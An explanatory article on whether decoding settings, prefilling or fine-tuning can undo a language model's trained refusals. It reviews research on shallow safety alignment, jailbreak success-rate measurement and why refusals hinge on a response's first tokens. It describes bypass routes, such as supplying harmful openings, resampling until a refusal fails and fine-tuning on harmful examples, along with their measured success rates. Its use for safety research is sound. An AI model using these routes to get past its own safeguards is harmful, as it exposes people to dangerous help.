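# Can changing how a language model picks its words switch off its safety training? Decoding, refusals and the lifespan of jailbreaks

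## Where a model's refusal could be stored

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer them as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to hedge, which means adding a caveat, a disclaimer or an expression of uncertainty to an answer. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one of those tokens. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can replace that procedure without changing the weights. If a model learned to refuse through changes to its weights, can someone turn the refusal off by changing only the decoding?

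### From prompt to text

Developers first produce a base model by training a network on a very large body of text. They then turn it into an aligned model through instruction training and preference training, which raises the probability of answers that people or graders prefer. The weights stop changing when training ends, so neither a conversation nor a decoding setting alters them.

Generation runs as a loop. The software converts the prompt into tokens, along with any hidden instructions and the earlier conversation. Using its weights, the network compresses all of this into one long list of numbers, and compares that list with another that it holds for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary runs to between ten thousand and a hundred thousand or so tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Each comparison yields a raw score,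 the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. When T is 1, the formula gives the model's own next-token distribution. Decoding picks a token, the software adds it to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until decoding picks an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a length limit.

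Aboulalaâ splits decoding into two operations: reshaping the distribution, and drawing a token from the result. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after one or more of three settings have reshaped them:

- Temperature sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1.
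- Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is small where one continuation dominates and large where many are plausible.

After a cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It makes these cuts because a long answer gives unlikely tokens many chances to appear. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer has to continue from that mistake.

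Suppose, as an invented example, that only two opening tokens are possible after a harmful request, one that begins a refusal, with a logit of 6, and one that begins an answer, with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, the refusing token has a probability of 98.2%. Halving the temperature raises this to 99.97%, and doubling it lowers it to 88.1%. Greedy decoding always picks the refusing token. So does top-p at 0.95 with a temperature of 1, because the refusing token passes the threshold alone. Temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, and top-k and top-p only remove the least likely tokens. These settings can therefore change how often the answering token is picked, but they cannot make it more likely than the refusing token.

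### Four places for a refusal

The most obvious place a refusal could be stored is the model's weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base and aligned versions of two small models, using standard decoding, and GPT-4 judged the outputs. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the aligned version in none. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

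A refusal can also come from instructions in the context. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add text before the conversation telling the model to avoid certain subjects. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes these developer messages as instructions that the model should follow whatever the user sends. The messages are ordinary text, so the company can remove the rule by deleting them. The weights determine how closely the model follows them while they are there.

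A refusal rule could be built into the decoding procedure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists strategies that include grammar-constrained decoding, which permits only tokens that keep the output valid in a required format. A programmer could suppress harmful continuations by similar means. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods of aligning a model without retraining it by whether they act before, during or after decoding. Those that act during decoding include methods that reorder the candidate tokens to put harmless ones first. They often need access to the model's internals, which outsiders working with a closed model don't have.

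The remaining place is a filter outside the model, such as a safety classifier, which is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks harmful exchanges. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers that Claude Mythos 5 does not have. A Fable 5 user can therefore get a refusal that did not come from the model's own token probabilities.

The claim under test is that trained refusals and hedges are stored in the weights and appear as token probabilities, rather than being rules that the decoding software looks up. Ordinary sampling code fits this claim well. It receives a list of numbers and a few settings, and the random number that selects the token carries, as Aboulalaâ puts it, "no information about language". Nothing in temperature, top-k or top-p refers to weapons or medical advice. The gap that Qi and colleagues measured between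 base and aligned models also points to the weights, because the two versions differ in their training.

Even if the claim is right, it does not settle the opening question, because a refusal can be stored entirely in the weights and still be easy to get round. The weights fix the probability of refusing given the text so far, but decoding determines what that text is. One unlikely token early in an answer changes the probabilities of every token after it.

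### Three meanings of "switched off"

A model can fail to refuse by chance. If it gives the refusing token a 98% probability, plain sampling will pick a different opening about once in fifty draws. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of these differences were noise in the labelling, and many came from requests where the harm is debatable. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright-related requests as unstable, and none of those about self-harm. The overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often chance alone yields dangerous help, but they do show that one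 refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

A person can also suppress a refusal for a single answer. The simplest way is prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When Qi and colleagues supplied harmful openings of increasing length, aligned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Without the supplied opening, the same model is as likely to refuse the same request as it was before.

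Further training can remove a model's disposition to refuse. In another experiment by Qi and colleagues, a few steps of training on harmful examples raised an aligned Llama 2's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. Restoring the default decoding settings would not bring those refusals back, because the weights that produced them have changed.

Decoding can lead a model to answer a harmful request, either by chance or by forcing the answer, without changing its weights. Whether the weights have changed may matter little to someone who wants a single harmful answer, since the text is the same, but it matters a good deal to a developer, who can remove a decoding control from a hosted model but cannot recall altered weights from other people's computers.

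### What a person can change

Which of these routes is open depends on the person's access to the model.

| Access | Text | Decoding | Weights | Provider's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Own messages; app builders also write the instructions | Out of reach | Out of reach | In place |
| Interface with some decoding controls | Messages and instructions | Adjustable within the provider's limits | Out of reach | In place |
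| Full weights | Everything | Everything | Everything | Absent unless the user adds some |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its users are in the bottom row. Most people who use a chat application are in the top row. The rows overlap a little because some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which changes the weights without giving customers a copy.

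Programmers now have little control over decoding in some of the strongest hosted models (the middle row). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that prefilling returns an error. On Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page allows only a temperature of exactly 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, which barely changes the distribution. Moonshot AI fixes both settings for its hosted kimi-k2.6 model. OpenAI warns only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A programmer who pays for such a service may have no more control over decoding than a chat user.

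### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count changes to a system's configuration, including its temperature and decoding scheme, as jailbreak attacks, along with changes to the request.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a method gets the model to answer. Many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeds, so making more attempts raises the rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that with p at 1%, ninety attempts bring this chance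 to about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with one.

The test requests also vary in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests used in a large comparison of jailbreaks and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. When a model answers an acceptable request, the answer still counts towards the jailbreak's success rate.

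A person, or more often a program, then has to judge whether a response counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Checking only for the absence of stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while using a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. Much of the gap arose because responses merely translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 they reviewed from one model did.

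Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 responses. The best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes. With that judge, a model that never gave harmful help could still show a jailbreak success rate of about 6%, if its responses resembled those in the test. Repeated attempts make this worse. If these errors were independent, the judge would almost certainly count at least one of 100 failed responses to the same request as a success.

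Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the opening question, though its results depend on the number of attempts and the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the aligned Llama 2 7B and drew 100 responses to each at the default temperature of a popular program for running models locally. The phrase check counted all 50 requests as answered, and the stricter judge counted half. Some outputs were incoherent or off the subject, and the model dates from 2023, so both numbers are weak evidence about current systems. Nguyen and colleagues read the result as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", as one would expect if refusal depends on token probabilities.

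## How preference training changes next-word probabilities

Preference training makes refusals likely by changing the probabilities of answers that a model could already give. Developers usually first fine-tune a base model on example dialogues, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the step that normally follows, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

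### The training objective and its solution

Training on the score alone can push a model towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. For a prompt x and possible answers y, the goal is the distribution π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π₀ is the reference model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when π and π₀ are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under π₀.

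The best π has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Take a single prompt, add a multiplier λ that forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns this into

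π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The aligned probability is thus the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for problems of this kind long before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

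The same formula, solved for the reward, reads

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. Apart from that term, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities is a reward, which researchers call the implicit reward. Anyone with both models can calculate the log-ratio, and methods that combine models at each decoding step depend on being able to do so.

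Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the log-ratio to do without a reward model. It assumes, as RLHF usually does, that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, so Z(x), which would be very expensive to compute, cancels out. The developer can then train the language model directly on people's choices by minimising

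−log σ(β · log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

where y₊ is the answer that people preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the implicit reward currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

### A worked example

Suppose that a base model opens its reply to a certain harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, and that this model serves as the reference. Suppose also that all refusals earn the same reward, that all other replies earn the same lower reward, and that the gap between them is 10β. Dividing the formula for refusals by the formula for other replies removes Z(x) and leaves a simple rule:

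new odds of refusing = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The old odds of refusal are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new odds are about 1,159 to 1. The model now refuses 99.91% of the time and does something else 0.086% of the time, or about once in 1,160 replies.

A gap of 10β can reflect a moderate preference. If β is 0.1, the gap is 1 unit of reward, and under the formula for human choice, people would pick the refusal over the alternative only 73% of the time. A model trained to the optimum would still refuse almost every time.

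The remaining 0.086% includes responses that don't help with the harmful request. As Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, untuned base models often repeat the question, make up further questions or add background instead of answering. But the useful harmful answers that the base model could give are still possible, and are as common relative to its other non-refusals as before. The formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so as long as rewards are finite, the probability of a possible answer never drops to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a theorem that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum.

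The theorem describes an ideal solution, which real training can miss. As β approaches zero, even the ideal solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives this limit for image generators. Rewards can also grow without bound. If people prefer the refusal in every pair, a larger gap between its reward and the other response's always fits their choices better, so the gap keeps growing until training ends.

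The objective may also penalise a model only slightly for losing unlikely answers. In the worked example, with the lower reward set at zero, the ideal distribution scores 7.005β on the training objective, while a model that always refused would score 7.004β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β tends to push it towards a handful of high-reward outputs.

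Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty in preference training does not limit how far SFT moved the model from the original base model. Even so, softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, whatever the training. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that refusal training suppresses other answers without deleting them, but it does not determine how much probability those answers keep in a particular model.

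The formula above describes whole answers, but decoding works token by token. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives a single-token version, in which training multiplies a token's reference probability by exp(A/β). The advantage, A, is the value of continuing from that token minus the value of the position before the choice, counting both rewards and penalties. In the worked example, the refusing token has an advantage of about 3β, which multiplies its probability by 20. The alternative has an advantage of about −7β, which divides its probability by roughly 1,100. Where the choice of token makes no difference to the reward, the advantage is zero and the probabilities stay the same. In theory, then, preference training should change probabilities a lot where the choice of token strongly affects the reward, and only a little elsewhere.

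### How many tokens change

Lin and colleagues measured the changes in pairs of base and aligned models, such as Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They gave 1,000 requests to the aligned model and recorded its output under greedy decoding. They then fed the same text to the base model one position at a time and noted where the base model ranked the aligned model's token.

On average, the base model ranked the aligned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call a position "shifted" if the token falls outside the base model's top three. Between 5% and 7% of positions were shifted in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including two pairs whose assistant versions had received only SFT.

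The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". Words that begin refusals, apologies and disclaimers were also common, including "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember". Words that conveyed facts usually did not shift. In a reply about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first, along with most of the details of its weight and length. The two models differed most near the start of the answer.

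These figures were measured by having the base model read text that the aligned model wrote. They show that the base model would usually continue the aligned model's answer in the same way, not that it would have started one like it. A token's rank also doesn't show how much its probability has changed. In the worked example, the refusing token could be the base model's second or third choice at 5%. Lin and colleagues' method would not count that position as shifted, although the token's probability rises twentyfold.

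### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches the model which formats to use with its users. To test it, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any preference training. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and than those of an RLHF-trained OpenAI model in 65%. Lin and colleagues put three example answers and a set of instructions in the prompt, without changing the weights, and found that strong base models could then match or beat some aligned versions.

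The evidence on refusals was weaker. Thirteen of the 1,000 LIMA examples showed a full or partial refusal. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Chen, Perin and colleagues later applied the LIMA method to Llama 2 7B in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) and found that it made the model less safe. Its average harm score on a set of harmful questions rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00. Teaching a base model to answer in the style of an assistant can evidently make it more willing to answer harmful questions too. Lin and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, reduced the base model's score to 1.29.

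In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. They froze all the internal layers of a base model and trained only an adjustment to the final layer, which produces the logits, to match the aligned version's next-token distributions as closely as possible. Any gain had to come from the adjusted final layer using the base model's existing internal state differently.

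| Llama 2 model | Maths accuracy | Harm score | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| 7B base with adjusted final layer | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| 7B aligned | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 4.34 | 23% |
| 13B base with adjusted final layer | 22.6% | 1.00 | 55% |
| 13B aligned | 32.4% | 1.00 | 71% |

The adjustment reproduced all of the safety gain and all of the gain on a test of toxic language. By Chen and colleagues' averages, it recovered 58% of the gain in maths and 78% in truthfulness. The shortfall is visible in one maths answer, where the adjusted model laid out the problem step by step, as the aligned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

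Chen and colleagues also attached the adjustment to a model whose safety training had been broken by further fine-tuning, and recovered 88% of the alignment effect. For these older models and fairly blatant test questions, the base model's internal state already held enough information to tell when to refuse, and a modest change in how the final layer used it was sufficient.

Ordinary training does not necessarily put refusal in the final layer, even though a final layer can imitate it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions on judgments unrelated to safety. In one task, the models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not, and post-training made the answers worse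 on average. In another task, on negated statements, post-training corrected the answers of several base models that had represented the truth internally without using it.

In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the model turned its internal information into an answer, which fits the hypothesis. But Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another, and found that the change in the authorship task came from the early layers. Post-training left most of the model's knowledge in place, but it changed more than the last step before the output.

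Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object to using the final layer as the test because they see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what a linear layer can extract. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. The program may contain a prompt, training data or small changes to the weights.

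A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths problems, where pretrained models without such help scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Measured by program length, adapting a model can be superficial even for tasks that need reasoning. Program length also shows what post-training adds. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best maths score, while programs longer than about ten thousand bits barely helped the post-trained version. Post-training had included practice data for the same test, which may explain part of the difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusals.

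*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant perspective on SFT. The hypothesis fits reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, less well. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and several 1.5-billion-parameter models. The top tokens of an ordinary instruction-trained model and its base model differed less often as the answer went on. For the reasoning model and the small non-reasoning models, the share of positions with different top tokens fell to about 20%, then rose again and stayed near 30%. Many of the differing tokens were words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences.

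Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following. The difference in size complicates the comparison but probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a small reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one throughout. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion, in which formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 training examples while reasoning kept improving with more data.

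### Why a few changed tokens can matter

Changing a few tokens can greatly change a model's behavior, so the small number of shifted tokens does not show that alignment is only a thin layer over the base model. Suppose that the first token of a 200-token reply settles whether the model refuses, and that the base and aligned models would continue in the same way after it. Only 0.5% of positions have changed. In the worked example, the base model refuses 5% of the time and the aligned model 99.91%. The KL divergence between them is about 3.0 at the first position but 0.015 when averaged over the reply, so the models look nearly identical if only the average is considered.

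Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The next-token distributions were almost the same at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. They then had the trained model write solutions to competition maths problems, but let the base model choose the token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount.

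With the more conservative training method, replacing about 29 tokens per solution, or 5%, with the base model's choices lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the base model's level. For a stronger model that scored 44.8%, this took replacing 173 tokens, or about 10%. Conversely, when the more conservatively trained model supplied about 38 tokens per solution and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose from 8.2% to over 25%. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable on their own, but they led to errors later in the solution.

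The experiment also exposes a weakness in counting shifted ranks. Even at the positions where the distributions differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' method would therefore have classed most of these important positions as unshifted or marginal.

The experiment shows that a small share of changed tokens can account for nearly all of a trained behaviour. For refusals, this means that training can change behaviour greatly by altering a few tokens, and altering those tokens again may be enough to undo the change. The results concern maths and a different kind of reward, so they do not show how many tokens a refusal depends on. The team also found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so sparse change is not a general property of post-training.

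### A narrower range of continuations

Post-training also reduces the number of likely ways an answer can continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this in *LLM Probability Concentration* with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that only ever had one possible token would have a factor of 1.

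In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer the drop could be larger, from about 12 to 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

A narrow distribution gives random sampling fewer likely words to choose from. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and maths questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and top-p from 0.9 to 1.0. The accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the aligned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The protection was weaker in the smaller aligned Llama 3.1 8B, which dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%.

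The KL-regularised formula accounts for only part of the narrowing, because much of it happens before preference training. In one set of published checkpoints, SFT reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it only to 2.17. In OLMo 2, however, SFT caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter version, while DPO did in the 13-billion-parameter version.

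Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the related model Olmo 3 7B through three training routes. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The instruction-trained version kept 34% of the base model's diversity and the reasoning version 38%, whereas models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity during SFT, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models. Telling it to skip its written reasoning did not restore the diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the weights.

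Some of this lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The aligned models expressed a smaller range of content, but their vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's. A model can therefore refuse in many different words while remaining very unlikely to do anything else.

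Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model already contained the narrow paths and that alignment mainly steers the model onto them. They tested this by having the Llama 3 70B base model write answers and letting a much smaller aligned model supply a single word whenever the base model was unsure of the next one. Most insertions came early in the answer, and the base model's own branching factor dropped soon afterwards.

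Part of that drop would have happened without alignment, because base models also become more predictable as they continue their own text. When Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. Alignment lowered the branching factor from the start and made its early decline steeper, but the tendency to become more predictable came from generating text one token after another.

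## Why refusals depend on the first few words

Aligned models tend to refuse with stock phrases. On the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, the aligned Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training works largely by making such openings likely. They call safety alignment shallow if it changes a model's next-token distributions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.

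### Giving a base model the start of a refusal

If refusals depend mostly on their first few words, a base model should become much safer when its answer starts with those words. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the first words of a refusal for each base model, letting it continue, and having GPT-4 judge the results. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
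|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base Gemma gave fewer harmful answers than the aligned Gemma did without one (2.1%). This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary text.

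The experiment has two limits. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score on a five-point scale, so rambling or mildly harmful continuations counted as safe. They also supplied the opening words of the refusal themselves and tested only harmful requests. An assistant has to refuse harmful requests without refusing ordinary ones, and a fixed opening can't distinguish between them.

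Much of what safety training adds is visible in the probabilities a model assigns to its first token. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that the aligned Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", with a probability of only 0.26.

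### Where the aligned and base models differ

To see how far into an answer safety training reaches, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed these texts to the aligned and base versions of each model and calculated the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so once several words of a harmful answer were in place, the aligned model predicted the next word much as the base model did.

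Safety training can make a harmful answer rare by changing only how it starts, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the probability of the first token in a 100-token harmful answer from 50% to 0.05%, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the other 99 probabilities stay the same. But if the model produces that first token anyway, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was in the base model.

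Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. A hundred later tokens at 0.5 would still add up to 50, compared with 9 for five early tokens at 1.8, so "shallow" describes the size of the change at each position rather than the total.

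Much of the difference between the base and aligned models later in a response may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues looked at the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. An aligned model can keep its own style throughout a harmful answer without being any more likely to stop partway through.

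### Why training changes the opening most

Refusals depend on the first few words partly because of the example answers that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. People normally refuse a request at once, and Qi and colleagues point out that it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then decline. In the safe answers in the training data, words such as "Sorry" consistently come within the first few tokens, which *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls "refusal position bias". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checked 256 examples from a widely used safety dataset and found that most refusals declined first and then gave reasons. A model trained on such data gets many examples of refusals, but none that begin partway through a harmful answer.

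Reinforcement learning could in principle fill the gap, because the model trains on its own answers. But a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely begins a harmful answer, so there are few for training to correct. In the worked example above, only about 86 of every 100,000 training replies would open with anything other than a refusal.

Preference data may also lead training to focus on the start of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal separating preferred answers from rejected ones often lies in the early tokens.

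*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) turns the argument about reinforcement learning into a theorem. The theorem uses the expected harm of the finished answer, which is the average harm over the ways the model might continue the text so far. Each new token can raise or lower this expected harm. The training signal at a position equals the covariance between the expected harm after each possible token and the direction in which the weights would move to make that token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position provides no training signal for reducing harm.

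Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which an answer's harmfulness is settled. If the first five tokens always determine whether an answer is harmful, training to reduce harm sends no signal to the sixth token or any later one. As in the single-token formula in the previous section, a token that doesn't affect the reward has an advantage of zero. Young also shows that when the penalty for harm is small, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to how much information that position's token provides about the harm.

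Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well developers optimise them. This holds only under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem averages over answers that the model itself would write, so it does not cover training on other texts. Qi and colleagues used such texts to extend the change to later tokens, adding artificial examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The result about KL divergence also treats each position as having its own adjustable weights. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so a change meant for the first token can alter later ones.

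### The gradient explanation

Young's argument depends on what the reward distinguishes. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, base their explanation on what the base model can already predict. Their explanation covers both SFT and DPO. This matters for DPO in particular, because its rejected answers can be full harmful texts, and training then includes the later positions of a harmful answer.

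Lyu and colleagues start by assuming that, after some early position in a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. They call this autoregressive consistency. Under this assumption, once a refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it almost word for word.

The next step concerns softmax. Let A be the table of derivatives that records how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes slightly. The sum of the squares of its entries, written ‖A‖², has an upper limit:

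‖A‖² ≤ 1 − Σᵥ p(v)² ≤ 1 − p(y)² < 2ε

Here p(y) is the probability of the actual next token. When the model is nearly certain, ε is close to zero, so small changes in the logits barely change the probabilities. If C is the most that the logits can respond to a change in the weights, the probabilities respond by less than C√(2ε).

For SFT, each late token then contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. DPO's gradient is a weighted difference between such terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so the same limit applies up to a constant factor. Most of the gradient must come from the opening, where the base model could either refuse or comply.

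The last step extends this result from the first update to all of training. Because the update hardly alters the model's predictions at later positions, they remain confident, with a slightly larger ε, and the next update is also small there. Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that the later distributions stay close to the base model's throughout training if the learning rate is low enough for the number of updates.

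In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for example, the push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a refusal's opening word has a probability of 5% and a later word has a probability of 99%, the opening word gets a push of 0.95 and the later word gets 0.01.

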